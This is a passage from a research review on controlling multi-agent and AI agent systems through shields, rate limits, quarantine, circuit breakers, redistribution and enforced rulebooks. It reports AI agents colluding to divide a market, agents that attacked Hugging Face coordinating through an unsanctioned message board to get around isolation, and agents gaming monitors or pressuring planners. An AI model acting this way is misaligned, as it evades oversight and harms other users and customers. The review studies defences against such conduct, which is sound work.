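Most of the coordination happens beforehand, and it can take a lot of computation. In three of the six test environments, including a robot warehouse, the specification allowed no simple split into independent masks. In the largest cases, the software searched up to 12,001 combinations of obligations and certified up to 390. A selection algorithm then tried certified contracts during training and favoured those that led to higher team rewards. Where ordinary split shields were possible, teams using contracts earned higher rewards than teams using those shields, and came close to the level of a shielded team under central control. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*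 (2026) also reports that agents that see only part of their surroundings reached many targets without collisions.

All these tests took place in small simulated worlds with a known model. Nobody can list every message a language-model agent might write and everything that might follow, so for these agents an intervener has to restrict tools instead. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and that the system let it use only the software interfaces and database tables that the role permits. This is practical but doesn't guarantee that the permitted actions are harmless in combination, and harmful collective patterns often consist entirely of permitted actions.

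### Slowing, disconnecting and isolating agents

A rate limit permits an action but caps how often an agent can take it. This helps when the harm comes from volume, as when many assistants overload a shared service, because the intervener doesn't have to judge any single request. Rate limits also slow a cascade, which gives the intervener more time to investigate, but they slow useful work too.

Cutting or weakening links between agents goes further, and a little mathematics shows why even a partial cut can be effective. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey of failures in trading systems built on language models, uses a branching-process model to work out when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. In the simplest model of this kind, each compromised agent contacts *k* others and compromises each with probability *p*, so it creates *R* = *k* × *p* new cases on average.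 If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents. If *R* is below 1, it dies out after reaching an average of

1 / (1 − *R*)

agents, including the first. With eight contacts and a 20% chance of compromising each, *R* is 1.6. If the intervener halves the number of contacts, *R* falls to 0.8 and the average outbreak stops at five agents. The intervener doesn't need to know which agent started it. This model treats each exposure as independent, however. *From Spark to Fire* found that repeated exposures from several neighbours compound, so a densely connected group would probably need deeper cuts. The survey lists filters that take the pattern of connections into account as one defence.

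Tomašev and colleagues would also build in some permanent barriers. For example, an agent in the part of the market that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call an agent in the part that holds data.

Quarantine isolates particular agents and leaves the rest running. Tomašev and colleagues propose triggering quarantine and strict resource quotas automatically when monitoring shows a dangerous jump in capability. Possible signs include agents monopolising computing power, creating new agents unusually fast or suddenly succeeding much more often on benchmark tasks.

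The best evidence for quarantine comes from the London Stock Exchange, which suspends continuous trading in a single stock after a sharp price move. According to the Keynes Fund's *Summary of Project Results*, such a halt reduced volatility in the stocks that continued trading and narrowed the gap between their buying and selling prices. This supports isolating a source of trouble before it spreads, but agents, unlike stocks, can try to get around their isolation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, which would have stayed open if an intervener had cut only the approved links.

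### Halting a whole market

The most forceful limit is to stop all agents at once. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with this. They are a reasonable comparison because their many participants, often trading programs, react to one another, and a fall in prices can cause further falls. After the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the US exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), a group of exchanges and trading firms, traces how often the exchanges have since had to adjust the thresholds that trigger a halt.

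The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, when a 4.54% fall stopped trading for 30 minutes. Prices kept falling after the market reopened, and 24 minutes later a second threshold closed it for the day. Regulators judged that the thresholds were too tight, since the index had fallen that far on 11 days since 1945. In 1998, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too loose for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. The fall never reached 10%, so trading in shares continued and some securities dropped to one cent.

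A much smaller breaker did trip that afternoon, when the futures exchange CME automatically paused trading for five seconds in its E-mini contract, which tracks the S&P 500. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. The trading program behind the original large sale kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The recovery therefore began without any change in that program's behaviour, and the main attraction of a hard limit is that it doesn't depend on such a change. However, one pause can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

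Under the rules introduced after 2010, US trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% fall halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
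|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series. But CME halted its futures manually about a minute later, after hearing the announcement on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Anyone intervening in a multi-agent system faces the same difficulty if the agents are spread across several platforms, and software agents can do a lot in a minute.

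The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But prices fell further after every halt, and the halts covered the whole US market, so no comparable market kept trading to show what would have happened without them. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold and thought it probably would have been fine without the halts.

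China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, closing seven minutes after it reopened. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and the authorities suspended the breaker that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

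### How an approaching halt can speed up a crash

China's circuit breaker may have helped cause the price falls that triggered it. If investors expect trading to stop soon, some sell while they still can. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how this can happen even if no one panics. Their market has two kinds of investors, who disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. The more optimistic investors would normally borrow to buy extra shares, which is safe because they can sell some if bad news arrives. Once the market closes, they can't sell, and a further fall in value could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to clear their debts before the closure, so at the threshold the price must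 fall far enough that the pessimists are willing to hold the shares.

Optimists expect this and start selling earlier. As the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be with no breaker. The effect is stronger when pessimists own only a small share of total wealth, because the price then has further to fall before it reflects only their view. One benefit in the model is that very large price swings within a day become rarer. However, trading in the model never resumes before the final payout, which is closer to China's closures than to a 15-minute pause in the US.

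The model implies that data from a period without a circuit breaker will understate how often the breaker will trip, because the breaker changes how participants behave. An intervener that chose a threshold from an agent system's past logs could underestimate how often it would be reached for the same reason. For instance, if a halt would freeze access to a shared resource, agents would have a reason to grab more of it as the halt approached.

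The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the model against E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the closest circuit-breaker threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading increased. These patterns fit the model, but volatility tends to rise in steep falls anyway, so they don't show how much the breaker contributed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a small group of stocks that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull toward the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold.

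The exchanges dispute this. The working group argued that prices in March 2020 fell past 7% and settled at levels unrelated to any threshold, so the threshold had not attracted them. This objection is weak because the model predicts that prices reach the threshold sooner, and they can still fall further afterwards. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, has a stronger objection. It reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and four halts are little evidence either way. The magnet effect is probably real for tight thresholds with long closures, but it is much less certain for wide thresholds with short pauses.

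If so, the design of a halt matters a lot. Chen recommends setting thresholds wide enough to allow for the market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a halt triggered by volatility has smaller harmful side effects than one triggered by price.

A halt should also last long enough for the problem that triggered it to pass. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a fault that produces bad orders for a fixed period. That period keeps running while trading is stopped, so a long enough halt can outlast the fault. But waiting won't help if agents still have the same incentives when they restart.

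### Circuit breakers for agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues want to bring circuit breakers into economies where agents trade with one another. Their design responds in tiers, so that a full stop is the last resort. Monitoring software would watch for volatility and other signs of systemic risk, such as:

- a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents;
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources;
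- a surge in new tools created within the network.

In the first and lowest tier of response, the system raises transaction costs or limits the rate of requests for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market. This tier combines pricing with direct limits. The top tier pauses all non-essential agent activity across the system. For a sudden acceleration in capabilities, Tomašev and colleagues add emergency measures, such as disabling the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

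In this design, a halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it, whereas a stock exchange reopens after a set time. Waiting for the analysis avoids restarting with the same fault, as the US market arguably did in 1997, but an unfamiliar problem could keep the whole system down for a long time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also call for safe ways to resume work if analysis shows that the halt was unnecessary.

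Stopping the agents completely is also harder than stopping trades. An agent may already have handed parts of its task to other agents, which will keep running after it stops, so the system has to track every delegated process. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving some automated overseers the authority to interrupt agents, since people may react too slowly.

They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, so that the agents can't game it. This might weaken the magnet effect, because agents can't rush to act before a threshold they don't know about. The agents could still learn roughly where the threshold is after a few halts. Secrecy also makes it harder for the agents' owners to foresee or challenge a restriction.

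The tiered scheme is still a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify numerical thresholds for the breakers, and they say researchers need to build and evaluate prototypes of such markets, starting with narrow, controllable uses. Alqithami has tested some similar steps, including throttled links and a freeze on learning, but only in simulation. The experience of stock exchanges suggests that the thresholds will need several revisions, and that a prototype should include agents that know a halt may be coming.

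## The case for redistributing resources

Many collective harms come from how resources are divided among agents, and redistribution changes that division directly, whereas charges and hard limits act on agents' behaviour. In the hoarding experiment by Huang and colleagues, agent B had no cheap processor hours because the other two agents held them all. Fining those two afterwards would not have given B any.

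The main advantage of redistribution is that nobody has to establish fault. Identifying the agents that caused a collective harm can be slow, and their owners may dispute the answer, whereas an intervener that only moves resources mainly needs to know who has what. Redistribution can also compensate the agents that bear the harm, which a fine or a block doesn't do by itself. It may also raise output, because an agent that has run out of resources can't contribute to a shared pool even if it would gain by doing so.

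### Compensating the other nine

In the ten-agent game, the urgent agent paid a charge of 27, which equals the total the other nine lost when it withheld its contribution. If the intervener divides the charge among them, each receives 3 and is back at 30. The urgent agent ends with 40, compared with 30 if everyone had contributed, so it gains 10 and nobody loses.

This works for any number of withholders. Each withheld token lowers every other agent's payoff by 0.3, and a charge of 2.7 split nine ways gives each of them 0.3 back. An agent that contributes everything therefore gets 30 whatever the others do. Its compensation depends only on the others' choices, so the payments don't weaken its incentive to contribute.

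A simpler scheme would share the charge equally among all ten agents, but the urgent agent, which caused the loss, would then get 2.7 back, and the others would reach only 29.7. The charge would also deter less, because withholding a token would cost 2.43 instead of 2.7. The intervener can correct for this by charging 3 per token. The urgent agent then pays 30 and gets 3 back, and each of the others receives 3.

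Both schemes require the intervener to know who withheld. Suppose it sees only each agent's total at the end of the round. It could take a fraction *t* of every total and share the proceeds equally. Contributing one token lowers an agent's own total by 0.7 but raises the group's average by 0.2, so an ordinary agent gains by contributing if

0.2 × *t* > 0.7 × (1 − *t*)

This holds when *t* is above about 78%. At 80%, a lone free-rider has 37 before the transfer and 29.8 after it, less than the 30 it would get by contributing. The intervener has removed the incentive to free-ride without having to identify any free-rider.

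The drawback is that redistribution weakens the incentive to produce. An agent that earned one more token by working would keep 0.2 of it and get 0.08 back from the shared proceeds, so it would refuse any work that took more than 0.28 tokens' worth of effort. This doesn't matter in the game, where agents receive tokens without working, but it matters in any system where agents have to work for their resources.

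### Tax brackets that a planner learns

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studies this trade-off in a simulated economy where both the agents and the tax authority learn. Four or ten agents move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Each agent's reward rises with its income after tax and falls with its labour. The agents differ in building skill, which determines how much they earn per house. Without being told to specialise, the less skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

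A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and all the agents share the revenue equally. The planner can observe trades but not skills. In the main experiments, it tries to maximise

equality × productivity

Productivity is total income, and equality rises as the Gini index falls. Because the objective multiplies the two, the planner scores badly if it makes everyone equally poor or lets one agent take everything.

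Training the planner and the agents together is unstable, because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labour first and then taxes, which were highly random at the start. By the time the planner began to optimise, the agents had learned to respond to a wide range of rates.

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. As *LLM Economist* states it, the best tax rate at a given income is

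(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

In the tax formula, *G* is the weight the planner gives to extra income for agents above a given income level, *a* is higher when few agents earn much more than that level, and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where each agent decides once how much to work, the learned taxes matched the formula's. In the building economy, the planner's taxes scored higher than the formula's on equality times productivity, by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten.

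The formula did worse mainly because it assumes that agents don't affect one another. When taxes on the highest earner rose, that agent bought fewer materials, the price of materials fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less from trading. In the four-agent economy, a standard estimate of the elasticity from the data was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With *G* at 0.4 and *a* at 2, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would cut the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

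High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. Moving income this way saves no tax when rates rise with income, and the agents didn't do it under a version of the US federal schedule. An agent that avoids tax still receives its equal share of the revenue, so this is another way redistribution can reward the behaviour it is meant to offset.

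The learned taxes outperformed the other schemes even with this avoidance. However, productivity was always highest with no taxes, so the gain depends on how much one values equality. The ranking of the other schemes also depended on the objective. Saez's formula always beat the US schedule on a measure of total welfare that gives more weight to low earners, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking rests on the assumption that agents can respond only in ways the simulation includes. Agents in a real system might also hide income or move to another platform.

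This is mostly policy set in advance. The planner can revise its rates each tax year, but it learned how to set them over about a billion training samples. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use as real policy. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, points out that simulation results are only as good as the simulation's model of behaviour. That is a serious problem if the simulated agents stand in for people. It may be less serious for software agents, since an intervener could in principle run copies of the agents it will oversee, if their owners agree.

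### A rule trained on votes

A planner also needs an objective, and the product of equality and productivity is just one choice. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a redistribution rule to win votes from the people subject to it.

Groups of four people played ten rounds of a pot game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same smaller amount, or also 10. The researchers first examined three ways to divide the pot:

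- **Equal shares.** Contributions fell over time, as free-riding predicts.
- **Shares by amount contributed.** Each player got back 1.6 times its own contribution. Contributions rose, but inequality remained high.
- **Shares by fraction of endowment contributed.** A player that gave 2 coins out of 2 got as much as one that gave 10 out of 10. The poorer players learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

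Under the third rule, compensating players for unequal starting positions can weaken the incentive to contribute. If the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and everyone contributes everything, the pot grows to 25.6 coins and each player gets 6.4. The richest player puts in 10 coins and gets only 6.4 back, so they would do better to keep their coins.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, and tested it on new groups of real people. Each group played under the trained rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for further paid rounds.

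| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares by amount contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares by fraction of endowment contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The trained rule mainly rewards players for the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore corrects for unequal starting positions while penalising free-riders. Its narrowest win was over the rule it most resembles. When endowments were most unequal, it got 47.4% of the votes against that rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

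The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on selfish players failed because it paid mostly the three poorer players, who were the majority. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. With equal endowments, the two trained rules were about equally popular. A planner trained on a poor model of the agents can therefore fail where there is most to redistribute.

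Another weakness of training on votes, which Koster and colleagues acknowledge, is that a majority can vote to exploit a minority. This happened in a small *LLM Economist* simulation, where three language-model workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

The rule is applied in every round, but it was fixed during training and has no memory of earlier rounds, so it is also a policy set in advance. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop policies, with elected people still deciding whether to adopt them.

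### Sharing a pool that can run out

A later experiment comes much closer to live correction. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, a manager program hands out resources from a shared pool to four people in each of 40 rounds. Each person keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units and can't recover if it reaches zero. If the manager hands out all 200, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them about 57 to keep.

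With *R* units in the pool, the simplest managers give each player

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *s*

where *s* is the player's share of everything returned in the previous round. Setting *w* to 1 gives equal shares, and setting it to 0 gives shares in proportion to past returns. The researchers compared these rules, and an even mixture, with a manager trained on simulated players to maximise the total that players kept. Forty groups of real people played under each.

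| Manager | Pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Even mixture | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained manager | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Under equal shares, free-riding usually emptied the pool, and the Gini index was low because everybody had little. Proportional shares kept more pools from running out, but a player that returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and so could never return anything again. The trained manager produced about 150% more for the players than proportional shares did, with much less inequality.

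It did this by responding to the state of the game each round. When the pool was low, it favoured players that returned a lot and typically cut off the others for one to five rounds. It then brought them back with a generous allocation. As the pool filled, it shared more equally.

Koster and colleagues turned this into a simple rule by setting *w* to (*R*/200)²². The large exponent keeps allocations almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. The weight on equal shares is 10% when the pool holds 180 units, 32% at 190 and 80% at 198. In a new experiment, the simple rule did about as well in total as the trained manager and produced less inequality. Players also found it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the rule to them in full but deliberately told them only the trained manager's goal, which may account for some of the preference.

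*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated networks where agents share many small, overlapping pools and can't contribute if they have too few resources. Equal shares drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional shares held it at about 50% but produced a Gini index of about 0.65. On networks where a few agents have many links, a trained planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini index of about 0.3. The planner kept poorly connected agents from running out of resources, rewarded moderately connected agents for contributing, and stopped the best-connected agents from accumulating too much.

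These experiments give good reason to think redistribution can sustain a shared resource, but they weaken the claim that it can work without regard to fault. Dividing resources equally, regardless of behaviour, did worst in both experiments. The successful rules were based on what each participant had contributed, and the trained manager in the human experiment temporarily excluded free-riders. This was easy because the manager could see every contribution, which an intervener in a real system often can't.

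### Equal budgets and auctions

Dividing a resource equally can also waste it. In the hoarding experiment, an equal split of the 20 cheap hours would give each agent 6 hours 40 minutes, enough for its long block but not for its whole job. If the agents could trade, A and C could each buy 3 hours 20 minutes from B and finish their jobs. Output would be the same as under their alliance, but B would get paid.

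*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency and bids for computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his envy test, an allocation is fair if no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own. Users could still end up with very different resources, but only because they wanted different things.

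The market would set prices while the agents run, but the equal budgets and the auction rules are policy set in advance. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest refreshing the budgets periodically.

Returning the auction revenue to the bidders can give them a reason to bid dishonestly. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no agent can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. Suppose ten agents bid for a processor slot worth 20 to one of them and 10 to the next, and then share the revenue equally. If they bid honestly, the price is 10 and each agent gets 1 back. But if the second agent is confident that the first will bid 20, it can bid 19, which raises the price to 19 and its share to 1.9. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this tension between honest bidding and a balanced budget as fundamental, though researchers have trained neural networks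 to find rebate rules that reduce it.

Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal chances. Tomašev and colleagues note that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and use what they win more efficiently, and that people without agents would have no say. They also mention the "price of fairness", which is how far welfare falls below its highest possible level when an allocation has to meet a given standard of fairness. The scheme is still a proposal, and they report no tests of it.

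### Language models as planners

Language models make a planner quicker to build, because they can propose taxes or allocations without special training. In *LLM Economist*, a small Llama model set taxes for 100 simulated workers run by the same model, and the workers shared the revenue equally. The model's tax schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates, while a search over nearby schedules found one that raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better result, with a language-model planner that outperformed Saez's formula and two other tax systems.

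The first of these studies also found that workers took about 120 steps to adjust their behaviour after a tax change. Welfare reached 90% of the optimum when the planner revised taxes every 128 steps, but only 62% when it revised them every eight steps. Some of this gap may be because the eight-step runs were much shorter overall.

This is a strong objection to relying on taxes in an emergency, since a cascade could end before agents respond to new rates. It applies less to the transfer itself, because giving agent B some processor hours helps it immediately, even if A and C never change their behaviour.

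Language models may also be poor at deciding who should get what. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks one at a time to 12 smaller models, and counted each task as a benefit to the model that received it. They scored each allocator by multiplying equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini index, by the number of successful results per unit of cost. Most allocators concentrated tasks on strong performers, which reduced equality.

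The best model scored 30.13. A rule that gave each task to the recipient with the fewest so far scored 36.46, and random assignment scored 27.63, higher than 15 of the 20 models. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but before relying on a language-model planner, an intervener should at least compare it with a simple rule.

The models were also easy to influence. Threats and temptations in their instructions pushed them toward more equal but less productive allocations, and limits on answer length pushed them the other way. In a live system, agents that can message the planner would have a reason to try similar pressure for their own benefit.

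## The case for public rules with graduated sanctions

An institution governs agents through public rules, announced penalties and an enforcer. One argument for this approach is that agents can put pressure on a planner, but they have nobody to persuade when a simple program applies rules published in advance.

The main argument for public rules is that they can apply to agents with many different owners. In an open system, no single intervener can retrain all the agents or inspect their code. But the agents or their owners can all read a rule, and the intervener can apply the same consequences to every agent that breaks it. Owners can change an agent's instructions before it incurs a penalty, and can check afterwards whether the intervener followed its own rules. If penalties start small and grow only with repeated breaches, a false alarm does little harm to an innocent agent, so the intervener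 can act on weaker evidence.

### Closing a road or fining drivers

In normative multi-agent systems, explicit rules called norms govern the agents. Researchers distinguish between regimentation, which applies a norm through hard limits, and enforcement, which applies it through sanctions. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) give a traffic example in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*. A city can close a road so that no car can enter, or fine the cars that do. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, examine how to get agents to comply, including how to choose between these methods and set the punishment.

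An electronic institution is software that applies norms to agents without looking inside them. It defines the roles agents can take, the stages of their interaction, and the messages each role may send at each stage. In an electronic auction, for example, the software could refuse to pass on a bid below the current price (regimentation) and fine a winner that fails to pay (enforcement). The norms studied in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) typically combine a condition, a deadline and a sanction. For example, an agent that wins an auction might have to pay within an hour or lose its deposit.

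According to *Institutional AI*, researchers developed these institutions in the early 2000s, and by 2004 a system called AMELI could run them as a live service. Detecting breaches has remained difficult because an institution in an open system can monitor only part of what the agents do.

### Revising a fine that doesn't work

A published fine can be too low to matter, or so high that it stops useful breaches of the rule, and designers often can't tell which in advance. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore built a supervisor that revises fines while the system runs. In their simulation, cars circle a two-lane ring road. The city's goals are short trips and few halted cars, and it fines cars that break the speed limit. Some drivers will pay to speed, up to a maximum that depends on the type of driver.

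Suppose 60% of drivers would pay up to 2, another 30% up to 3, and the rest nothing. A fine of 1 or 2 leaves 90% of drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 3 leaves 30%, and a fine of 4 leaves none. These are upper limits, since traffic may prevent a driver from speeding. The supervisor then works in a loop:

1. It records how often drivers obey the limit and how often the city meets its goals, separately for each traffic condition.
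2. It estimates the probability of meeting the goals when drivers obey the limit, *G*ₒ, and when they break it, *G*ᵥ.
3. If the city meets its goals too rarely, the supervisor calculates how much the violation rate would have to change.
4. It picks an untried fine whose predicted effect is closest to that change, and starts again.

The change needed in step 3 is

(target − current success rate) / (*G*ᵥ − *G*ₒ)

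Suppose the city meets its goals 90% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40% when they speed. If 60% of drivers speed under a fine of 2, the city succeeds 60% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the share of drivers who speed must change by 0.2 / (0.4 − 0.9), a fall of 40 percentage points. A fine of 3 should cut it by at least 30 points and a fine of 4 by 60, so the supervisor tries 3. If 30% of drivers still speed, the city succeeds 75% of the time, and the supervisor raises the fine to 4.

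In six scenarios, each with 256 possible combinations of fines, this method took about five steps on average to find a satisfactory combination. Three search rules that ignored the data averaged 92 steps, though the best of them took about 31.

One scenario directly supports fines over hard limits. Most drivers in it were cautious, and the speed limit was low, at 3 metres per second. Only ten of the 256 combinations met the target, and all ten left some drivers speeding, so a device that prevented all speeding would have failed. In light traffic with an obstacle, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%.

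*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) extended the method to two rules at once, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. In the hardest of twelve experiments, a version that planned both changes together took about 12 steps on average, while one that calculated each change as if obedience to the other rule would stay the same took 52. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) revised the norms themselves. A 2016 controller by Kantert and colleagues first uses graph analysis to find suspicious groups of agents, then issues norms.

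The ring-road supervisor requires accurate figures for what each type of driver would pay, and its design assumes these amounts don't change. Malenfant's tests suggest that an intervener could measure such amounts for only some language models. Each revision is also tested on a live system, and a rule that keeps changing is harder for owners to plan around. The supervisor limits this problem by choosing the nearest suitable fine.

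### Two firms under a public rulebook

*Institutional AI* tests an institution on language-model agents. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In each round, they choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can't message each other, but each sees past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and keeps notes from round to round.

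The experiment replicates earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is its total output. In the case here, one firm can make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, while the other has the opposite costs. The table shows the results of three ways the firms could behave with these numbers.

| Behaviour | Price of each product | Profit per firm | Concentration |
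|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm competes | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.54 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 70 | 1,800 | 1 |
| Both restrict output and split each product equally | 70 | 1,500 | 0.5 |

Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for an even split between two firms. If the firms divide the market by product, each earns about 356 more per round than under competition, and customers pay more. The study grades each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The grade depends on how far concentration and each firm's specialisation in one product exceed their competitive levels. Dividing the market completely would be tier 4.

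The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, which was ungoverned, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, the firms' instructions also banned collusion, market division and restricting output. They warned that someone might monitor the firms but set no penalties. In the third, the researchers published a rulebook and enforced it.

The rulebook is a file that nobody can alter during a run. It contains a governance graph, which lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, then fined, then suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time. A fined firm can return to good standing by competing normally again, and two consecutive clean rounds earn it a credit that reduces its fine.

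| Status | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Warned | A public notice, with no cost |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds |

A detector and an enforcer apply the rulebook. The detector is a program with fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, outputs that stay unusually similar, high concentration, and specialisation in one product. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. The enforcer can make only the moves that the graph permits, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit. Before every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

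The study ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings.

| Outcome | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rulebook reduced the mean tier in every pairing. The written ban had little effect on average, though its effect varied a lot between models. With two Grok-4 Fast firms, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini firms it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. These are inexpensive models from 2025, so the result doesn't show that newer models would ignore a ban.

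### What made the difference?

Publishing the penalties was rarely enough to prevent sanctions. At least one firm received a warning or a more serious sanction in 81 of the 90 runs under the rulebook, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around round five on average. The enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended a firm only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. Some of these sanctions may have been false alarms, although the researchers set the thresholds to keep those rare. It seems more likely that firms usually started to collude and changed course after a sanction.

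Fines may explain the change. With the numbers above, a firm fined 35% of its profit from dividing the market would lose 630, more than the 356 it gained. At the 100% rate, it would keep nothing until it recovered. But fines didn't work on every firm. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid about $3,028 in penalties, and its notice still showed no clean rounds.

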